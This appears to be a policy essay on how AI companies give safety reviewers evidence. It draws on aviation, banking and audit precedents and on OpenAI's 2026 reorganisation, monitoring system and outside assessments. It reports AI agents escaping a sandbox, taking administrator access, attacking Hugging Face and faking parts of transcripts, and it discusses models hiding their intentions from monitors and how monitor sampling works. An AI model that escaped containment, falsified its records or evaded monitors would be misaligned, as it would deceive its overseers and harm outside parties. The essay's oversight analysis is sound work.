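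In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. One of them had learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed. The FAA group, which still believed that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions, left it out of its final report, and airlines' manuals and training left it out too. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022, so Boeing's admission is stronger evidence of what the FAA wasn't told than of Forkner's guilt.

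The embedded reviewers knew more than the FAA did. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result he considered catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. One authorised employee also asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could cause trouble.

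The employees who stayed silent may have trusted colleagues to resolve the problem or believed that the rules didn't require a report, rather than being afraid. But in a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Congress changed these arrangements in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf. Those employees can talk directly to FAA staff, and supervisors face penalties for interfering with them. Congress left the reviewers inside the company but tried to protect their independence.

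In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate than before, but that some remained, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to furlough. This is useful evidence about incentives, but it doesn't show whether the FAA receives more bad news. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight after workers failed to refit four bolts. Federal investigators found that Boeing had no record of the panel's removal. This was a manufacturing fault rather than a failure of design certification, so it doesn't test the 2020 reform directly, but it does illustrate that missing records deprive both embedded and separate reviewers of evidence.

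Boeing had information to disclose that an AI deployment team may not have. Its engineers had designed MCAS and written down how it worked, so one accurate document could have informed the whole FAA. A language model's ability to break into a network emerges in training without a specification, and the deployment team may learn of it only by looking for it. The FAA also had more power when it missed the change than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft and the group can only make recommendations.

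### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate possible losses. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in April 2011, set out how banks should check these models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed.

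At banks, effective challenge depended on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers had stronger incentives to object when the bank designed their pay sensibly and separated them from the people who built the model. They needed enough technical skill to follow the work. Their influence came from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers. A reviewer of an AI model needs much the same things, along with time.

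The regulators generally expected the staff who checked a model to have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in the verdict. But the regulators accepted that developers and users could sometimes do part of the checking best, as long as an independent person reviewed that work critically and did additional checks. Similarly, an AI company could let the deployment team run a difficult hacking test and have a separate reviewer rerun a sample of the tasks.

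SR 11-7 also dealt with access, mostly by telling banks what to document. Developers had to describe a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail. Banks were expected to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. This helps with the problem in Dye's theory, because a reviewer who knows that a model exists can ask why nobody has submitted it for review.

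In April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge, which requires expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing to bring about change. But the regulators now say that the quality of a check depends on its rigour and effectiveness rather than on the bank's organisational structure. They also accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before anyone has finished checking it. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

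The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. An AI company can therefore borrow the idea of effective challenge from banking, but it can't claim that US bank regulators have endorsed it for models like its own.

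The evidence that the approach works is mixed. Regulators kept its main principle after fifteen years of supervising banks, which suggests they found it useful. But they haven't published a comparison of banks that followed the guidance closely with banks that didn't, and one would be difficult to make because large banks all had reason to follow it.

JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 show that a separate review can miss serious problems. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which lost more than $6 billion on complex credit trades that year, had developed a new model to measure its own risk. A separate Model Review Group approved the model in January, nine months after SR 11-7 came out. The bank's internal inquiry later found that staff were running the model through spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average,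 the error probably made the trades look about half as volatile as they were. The inquiry also concluded that the review should have been more rigorous. The group was independent and had a say before the office adopted the model, but it doesn't appear to have examined closely enough how staff would run it.

Bank reviewers also have an advantage over AI reviewers because they can compare a model's forecasts with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that losses will exceed $10 million on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, a reviewer should see about two or three such losses. If there are ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, since that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand years of trading. The reviewer can work this out from the bank's accounts without relying on what the model's developers say. An AI reviewer can do something similar for frequent failures,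 such as an AI model ignoring instructions, but can't wait for a series of catastrophes to check an estimate of catastrophic risk. AI reviewers therefore depend much more on tests and the people who run them.

### OpenAI moves safety closer to research

OpenAI had begun rearranging its safety staff by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that preparedness work was spread across several teams, while all governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group. In principle, this was a sensible compromise, because specialists would work near the models and a separate committee would judge what they found.

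A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that working for the same company as a deployment team doesn't guarantee access to the team's evidence.

OpenAI went further in July 2026, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Wired first reported the changes. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less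 than two years.

Chen's explanation was a direct argument for embedding. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. GPT-4o's reviewers had about a week for their tests and would probably have welcomed an earlier role. Glaese had also led OpenAI's alignment work, so the company did not put its safety staff under someone with only product experience.

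The arrangement still puts one executive in charge of both research and the people who assess its risks. If a safety team wants three more weeks and a research team wants to start the next training run, Glaese may have to choose between two groups that report to her. She might make a better-informed choice than a distant committee would. But other leaders may hear only her decision, not the disagreement behind it.

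In August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's responsibilities (as cited in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*).

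The two accounts are closer than the denial makes them sound. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that nobody disputes that the work was divided among specialists. The accounts disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. For a reviewer, the practical question is whether anyone sees all the specialists' results together. A model might show moderate hacking ability in one group's tests and a tendency to ignore restrictions in another's, and neither result would look urgent to specialists who saw only their own.

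The Next Web also made a fair case for the change. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may understand the models better. Its counterargument was that regulators and colleagues know whom to ask when a named team is accountable for a judgement.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. It also reports, citing Wired, that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. The interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest that after such changes, even if the new structure is better, reviewers have to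 find out again who holds which files and who will answer their questions.

The Safety Advisory Group appears to have survived. In October, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to it and the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The group's position matters more now because it may be the main body that can compare the specialists' findings without managing their research.

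It is too early to judge the results. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, a day after Wired reported the reorganisation, so it can't have prompted that change and provides almost no evidence of how well the new structure works. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the kind of outcome supporters of embedding hope for, but it didn't test the new structure in a real dispute between safety and research staff.

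### Internal audit and the three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk so that they can have both embedded and separate reviewers. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls this the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its everyday risks. People in the second line set rules, give expert advice and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim and reports to the board rather than to management.

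At an AI company, the deployment team would be the first line and the safety reviewers the second. An internal auditor would check whether the review process worked, for example by comparing the scores in old capability reports with the original run files, but wouldn't usually decide whether a model was safe. In the earlier hacking example, this comparison would expose the 22 untested tasks.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued for this arrangement in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022) and *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He says that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that AI developers don't seem to follow established practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could identify safety procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a contact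 point for whistleblowers.

The second benefit bears most directly on information asymmetry. With the India test and the GPT-4 enhancements, for example, an auditor who reported to OpenAI's directors could have checked the safety board's approvals against the list of launches every quarter. The directors could then have learned of the discrepancy even if no executive had volunteered it and they had not suspected one.

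Audits are limited because auditors usually examine only a sample, often after the event. If 5 of a company's 50 capability reports contain serious omissions and the auditor checks 5 at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty report is about 42%. Checking 10 raises it to about 69%. A team that doesn't know which reports will be checked might be more careful, but these audits wouldn't reliably stop a particular dangerous release.

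The auditors also need to understand what they read. Someone trained in accounting could confirm that a report had the right signatures but miss that the testers had used the wrong version of the model. Directors might then feel reassured by an audit that had checked only the paperwork. A company could hire AI researchers as auditors, but many would come from the teams they were auditing or hope to join those teams later. Banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, so having them doesn't guarantee good judgement about risk. Schuett says that internal audit might not be enough and presents it as an obvious first step.

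The Three Lines Model doesn't forbid what OpenAI did in July. The Institute of Internal Auditors accepts that companies may blend the first two lines, and a small AI developer may have no choice if only a dozen people understand its newest model. The Institute insists only that the third line stay independent of management and have unrestricted access to the people and records it needs. When a company moves its safety reviewers closer to research to give them better information, they lose some independence, so the company has a stronger reason to employ auditors who answer to the board.

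## Which internal changes would give reviewers better evidence?

A company can change what its reviewers see without moving them to a different part of the organisation. Most of the proposals are mundane, such as logins, lists, storage settings and money for computing time. They depend to varying degrees on the deployment team's cooperation. An engineer who forgets to mention a failed run will probably also forget to enter it in a spreadsheet, so the more useful proposals have the evidence collected automatically or by someone else.

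### Opening the files

A reviewer with standing read access can open, but not change, transcripts, logs and test settings at any time without asking the team that produced them. In the earlier hacking example, a reviewer with access to the run files would have found the crashes and refusals behind the reported 20% within ten minutes. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, has staff read transcripts for simple failures like these so that a test doesn't understate what a model can do.

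The security department should control the accounts so that a team can't withdraw a reviewer's access just as a disagreement begins. A team could still keep a sensitive test from reviewers by running it on a machine outside the shared system. Disorganized files are probably a more common obstacle. Even a reviewer with full access can find almost nothing in 80,000 transcripts stored in folders with project codenames, so the people who run the test systems have to keep the files in order.

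OpenAI has given outsiders something close to this kind of access. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, could consult OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff for three weeks in July and August 2026. OpenAI's own reviewers may well see more, but its Preparedness Framework entitles them only to "all other relevant materials", so any standing access they have comes from custom or unpublished rules.

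### A register of every run

A register of all test runs, including abandoned ones, records when each run started, which checkpoint and settings the testers used, and how it ended. Even a list without scores would help, because a reviewer who knows that a test took place can treat an unreported result as a sign that the test went badly.

Medicine has used advance registration for clinical trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. Trials are slow and expensive, so registering one by hand adds little to the work. But AI staff may start hundreds of test runs in a day, mostly to find bugs in the test itself. They won't fill in a form for each run, so the test software would have to register it automatically at the start, before anyone knows the score.

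Engineers could still avoid the register by calling a real test "debugging", or by trying hacking prompts in an ordinary chat window. Reviewers could catch some of this by comparing the register with the company's records of computing use. Suppose a test normally takes 400 hours of processor time. If the records show 3,600 hours for that test and the register lists one run, eight runs are probably missing. This comparison would not reveal the informal chats, because they use so little computing time.

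A register also omits tests that nobody ran. To find them, the reviewer has to compare it with a list of required tests, which the company should write before seeing any results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a report on the results but not a list of attempts, so the register is still only a proposal for OpenAI's release reviews.

### Records that nobody can edit

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file after it is saved, usually for a fixed period. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI recommended it in late September 2026 for AI agents' transcripts, so that investigators could rely on them and nobody could edit them by accident.

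OpenAI also had its own models in mind. During the July incident, its agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. An administrator can usually delete ordinary logs, so investigators who rely on them are trusting records that the agents could have changed.

The same storage would also work for documents people write, such as Google's risk assessment for Bard or the scores OpenAI sets in advance as warning levels.

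Someone outside the deployment team has to control administrator access, or the team could switch the protection off. The protection also covers only what reaches the storage, so the system can preserve a transcript that was already incomplete when it arrived. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI addresses part of this problem in its monitoring of sensitive work, where automated investigators compare an agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence. If the network log shows an internet connection and the transcript doesn't, one of the two records is faulty.

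OpenAI called its September recommendations "best practices" that reflected what it had learned. This suggests that OpenAI already follows some of them, but doesn't establish that it keeps all its transcripts in write-once storage.

### Money to repeat a test

A reviewer can find a crash by reading the transcripts, but the transcripts of a weak test may look normal. Suppose that in the hacking example the model properly attempted all 50 tasks and solved 10, but ran out of time on many of the rest. With a longer limit it would have solved eight more, raising its score to 36%, above the 35% threshold. The reviewer, who doesn't know this, repeats 10 of the 40 unsolved tasks, chosen at random, with the longer limit. The chance that those 10 include at least one of the eight is about 92%. One extra success wouldn't show that the model crosses the threshold, but it would justify repeating the other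 30 unsolved tasks.

A reviewer who controls a fairly small budget could expose a weak test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, but it relies on the company's leadership for the resources to run them. A research manager who needs the same processors for a training run has a reason to delay the reviewer's repeat of a test. The reviewer also needs a copy of the test software that works without the original team's help and permission to use a version of the model with its refusals removed.

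After tightening security in August, OpenAI kept many research jobs on hold until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. It said it was moving safety and alignment work first. That priority affected the order in which work could restart, but it did not give reviewers computing time of their own.

### When evidence is missing

All these measures help the reviewer notice when evidence is missing. A company also needs a rule for what to do then, and the natural one is a form of "block unless shown safe", in which a release waits until the reviewer has the required evidence.

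OpenAI comes close to this with its safeguard requirement for High-capability models and its stage-by-stage reviews. In September it also recommended that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels that would block progress. This is a sensible extension, because reviewers learn less about real use from the test results of a model that recognises the test.

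But the filibuster clause still lets the chief executive go ahead while the Safety Advisory Group waits for an answer. A deadline could prevent endless delay without that clause. For example, the reviewers might get ten working days, starting only when the last required item arrives. A team that delivered everything early would get an early decision, and reviewers who missed the deadline would lose their say in it. If the chief executive wanted to go ahead without an item, they would sign a waiver naming it, and the board would receive a copy the same day.

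Teams would then argue about which tests belong on the list. The easiest way to evade the rule is to reclassify a difficult test as optional or replace it with a weak one. Reviewers therefore need a say in what goes on the list, and the list should be hard to change once a launch date is set.

### Claim, argument, evidence and a critic

A safety case is supposed to explain why a model is safe, which complete, unalterable files don't do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers can also use safety cases for decisions about internal deployment.

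The author starts with a claim, such as "we can test this model's hacking skills without it attacking anyone outside the company", and divides it into parts that somebody can check. For this claim, the parts might be that the sandbox (a sealed computing environment) blocks the internet, that monitors notice any escape, and that staff stop the test before an escaped model does harm. Each part needs evidence, such as the results of deliberate attacks on the sandbox. Finally, an assigned critic tries to show that one of the parts is false, or that the claim could fail even if every part were true.

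A safety case is stricter than OpenAI's Capabilities Report, where a low score can end the inquiry. Its author has to explain why a low score is reassuring, and reviewers can easily spot any part that lacks evidence.

Evidence that the author left out is much harder to spot. Suppose the team running OpenAI's hacking tests had written the case above in early July 2026. It could have described how the sandbox worked and how well the company's monitors performed. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the test in which the attack began. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May. A critic who had only the written case could have checked every step and found nothing wrong, but one who also had the incident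 records and a list of unmonitored tests could have refuted two of its three parts in an afternoon.

The deployment team in this hypothetical example need not have hidden anything, because it may not have heard about the May escape. A safety case written only by that team contains what the team knows and thinks relevant, like any other summary. It may mislead more than other summaries, because an orderly argument looks complete.

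In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined that work. BAE had also left about 40% of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, had failed to examine the case properly. An AI company that appoints a critic therefore also needs to make sure the critic examines the underlying evidence, and should probably give the critic some credit for finding flaws.

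OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 applies the idea to reinforcement learning, covering how to train, contain and monitor the model. Developers would check training data both by hand and with AI agents, and use checkpoints from the newest training runs to attack their own sandboxes. They would also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that it doesn't learn to write reasoning that pleases them. None of the measures The Indian Express describes assigns anyone to argue against the case.

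The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star we are building towards" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power was difficult because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The proposal did not cover internal or external deployment, so it would not by itself have improved the evidence for a release decision.

Mowshowitz notes that by November 18, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and had agreed to show related documents to Transluce, one of its outside assessors. The company has therefore moved beyond a proposal, but it is much harder to tell how rigorous the cases are and who inside the company tries to find flaws in them.

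### One body that tests and another that decides

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues propose a permanent Internal Deployment Team to gather evidence. The team would test a model, monitor its use inside the company and restrict who could use it and for what. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would make the decisions. Before internal use began, the company would also write a system card for cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

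The design's main attraction is that the first body would produce much of its own evidence. A team that grants permissions knows who is using the model, and a team that runs the monitors sees failures at the same time as the engineers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, mostly waits for a report. Separating the two bodies also means the testers don't have to defend their own decisions.

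However, the board would then depend on the Internal Deployment Team, and a new information gap could open between them. The team might tire of raising doubts that the board dismisses, or might condense 40 pages of them into a slide, as happened to the Columbia engineers' analysis. The board could protect itself by reading a few transcripts at random and by hearing the deployment team and the testing team in the same meeting, so that each could correct the other. A company could also give the team too little staff or computing time while leaving its formal powers unchanged. Stix and colleagues published the design in 2025 as a recommendation to companies, and it was only a prototype at the time.

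### Alerts that reach several teams at once

Better evidence helps little if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI had other warnings of the July attack besides the escape in May. On June 27, two weeks before the attack began, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

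OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 18, a response to the attack, cover reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of its stronger models, and any tool use by Astra. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more depth. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

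If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or are expected to pause the activity. The joint page matters most for the information gap, because researchers no longer hear of a failure days before the safety staff do. The deadline also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what the Columbia engineers faced. Someone still has to judge that proof, and OpenAI doesn't say whether research staff can dismiss an alert over a safety reviewer's objection.

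When OpenAI described the system again on October 29, the rule had limits in practice. False alarms made it impractical to page people about every alert at all hours, so only alerts from frontier training could page someone at night. OpenAI sent other alerts during working hours and switched off pages about the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It was still building a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, though NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts could already trigger a pause. IT之家 explains that the "Control Room" for halting research models works across projects because OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models.

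False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous sessions are rare. Suppose a company monitors a million agent sessions a week and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. Staff who answer 100 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert too quickly. OpenAI's later rounds of automated investigation should remove many of the false alarms, but the company hasn't published its detection rates, so outsiders can't work out what share of its alerts are real.

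The opposite error is a dangerous session that the detectors never flag. To look for such sessions, OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to a second stage for closer review. If the detectors miss a behaviour in 60 separate sessions, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of those sessions reaches the second stage. If they miss it in only one, the chance is 5%. All activity from frontier training and internal Codex use skips the detectors and goes straight to the second stage.

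OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it, though this varies considerably between kinds of work. The percentage applies only to running monitored models, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

The company also replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident through its new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, Business Today reports. Even if staff had used their full half-hour, they would have had more than a day left. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The engineers had also strengthened the system after learning what the attack looked like, which made it easier to detect. A replay also can't show whether people would have acted on the alert,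 and in June they let the test continue. The monitors' quick detection of the September escape is better evidence because nobody knew the escape was coming.

The monitors depend partly on what a model writes as it reasons. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. For instance, when a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged. If it lowered the reward, the model might learn to keep the same behaviour and stop mentioning it.

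### Access against security

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means each person gets only the access their job requires. A reviewer who can read everything is an exception, and anyone who stole that reviewer's password could read everything too. In the same August post that announced expanded monitoring, OpenAI said it was reducing "standing privileges" in its research systems. It didn't say that reviewers had lost any access, but standing read access is a standing privilege, so giving it to reviewers conflicts with reducing such privileges.

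Tiered access reduces the conflict. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers for the use of advanced internal models, based on need and possibly on security clearance, after studying how other industries limit access to things like dangerous pathogens. A company could treat test evidence in a similar way:

| Material | Who can open it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Register of runs, scores and test settings | All safety reviewers, at any time | A log of every query |
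| Ordinary transcripts and monitoring logs | Reviewers assigned to that model | Query log; no bulk downloads |
| Transcripts with details of weapons or unpatched software flaws | Cleared specialists | Company devices that stay on site |
| Checkpoints | Assigned reviewers can send prompts | Nobody on the review team can copy the weights |

The last row matters most for security. A reviewer can learn a great deal about a model by querying it through an interface, without holding weights that a thief could steal and run. The on-site devices are also realistic, since the METR and Redwood researchers worked on OpenAI's machines, which never left the building.

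Access tiers fail if the deployment team decides what belongs in each one. The team could hide an embarrassing transcript from most reviewers by marking it as hazardous. Reviewers should therefore be able to see at least the title and date of every file, and to appeal to someone outside that team.

A log of queries discourages leaks, because security staff can see who opened what. Internal auditors can also use it to check whether a reviewer approved a model without opening any transcripts. The deployment team shouldn't have access to the log, or they would learn what a reviewer suspected before the reviewer was ready to ask about it.

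### Overload, delay and silence

Reviewers with more access also have more to read. At three minutes each, 100,000 transcripts would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A random sample of 300 would take 15 hours. If 1% of the transcripts contain a certain failure, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, but if only one in 10,000 does, the chance is 3%. Reviewers would have to use automated searches to look for rare failures, and check those searches against known cases.

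Delay is another drawback. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and it accepts that its new requirements slow releases. Rivals with looser rules can use that time, and customers wait longer for improvements. Teams can avoid some of the delay by recording their runs from the beginning, so that they don't have to reconstruct them in the week before launch. But repeating tests and attacking a safety case will take time however well a company organises them.

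The hardest drawback to measure is the evidence reviewers lose when staff avoid creating records. An engineer who knows that a reviewer, and perhaps one day a court, will read the project's chat channel may raise a worry in person instead. Another might avoid an exploratory test because an alarming result would go in the register and someone would have to explain it.

A company can limit this by giving reviewers standing access to machine-generated records, such as run files and network logs, but not to casual conversation. It can also promise not to punish anyone for a bad result on the register, for the same reason that OpenAI doesn't lower a model's reward when a monitor flags it. Engineers will believe the promise only after someone registers a very bad result and still receives their bonus.

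## Can outside assessors close the gap?

One argument for using outside assessors is that they have no bonus at the company to lose. Outsiders have tested AI models for years, usually through an interface and shortly before release. In 2026 OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, who work inside the company with access to some of its systems and staff.

An outside assessor may get evidence that an internal reviewer can't. If a company has publicly agreed to give an assessor access, refusing a request can embarrass it, whereas a refusal to its own reviewer normally stays private. An assessor can also check the deployment team's account by examining how the developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this confirmation. In the earlier hacking example, an assessor doing this would have found the 12 crashed tasks.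 A new test by outsiders might have produced a different score without revealing what was wrong with the first one.

Directors benefit too, because they no longer depend on executives for everything they know about a release.

### When the outsider knows less than anyone

Outside assessors usually start with less information than the internal reviewers they are supposed to help. They don't know the project names, which tests staff dropped, or which engineer to ask, and the company often decides what to show them.

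Suppose a deployment team's report leaves out ten serious failures. An assessor who can search all the run files and has a 60% chance of spotting each failure would find about six. An assessor who sees only the files the team selected might find none, and would then tell the board that the report looked right, making the board more confident in an incomplete report.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with strong technical staff, ran into a version of this problem in April 2026, when it was unable to run proper tests of the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. That may well be true, but AISI could not verify it.

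When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR could test the model, but the questionnaire answers were the company's own account. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say on which findings from outside testers went into its system cards.

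*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

METR had already tried reviewing companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public details METR could publish.

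### What METR and Redwood could examine

After the July attack, OpenAI let outsiders see much more. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days on its premises and published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough computing capacity to analyse them quickly. Its staff answered questions and collected data on request. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

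*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI had defined. The investigators said they did not examine earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and were not asked to check its claims.

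These limits matter for the information gap inside OpenAI. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents did, but it wasn't their job to establish which employees had known about the earlier warnings or why nobody had stopped the test. The escape that an internal team saw in late May was outside the period they examined.

The investigators also had little time. Three people working eight-hour days on site would have had less than nine minutes for each transcript. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. The transcripts were also imperfect, since OpenAI's agents had faked small parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated.

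OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted in the text. They also disclosed that they had changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but readers can't judge how much those changes mattered.

METR wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to let them run the models involved and analyse training data.

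### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access. On September 12 Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, promising "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Neither company's phrase specifies which kind of employee it refers to. OpenAI restricts employees' access by job, so an assessor with a salesperson's permissions might be able to read plenty of office chat but hardly any run files. METR offered a more useful standard in October, saying that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

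Outside evaluators have since reported on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentioned their report in November as an example of what outside evaluation had already achieved. It doesn't show that Anthropic gave the evaluators the access it had promised.

### OpenAI's four pilots

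OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked these pilot assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Assessor | Subject | Main materials |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, training records, monitoring systems |
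| METR, first assessment | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
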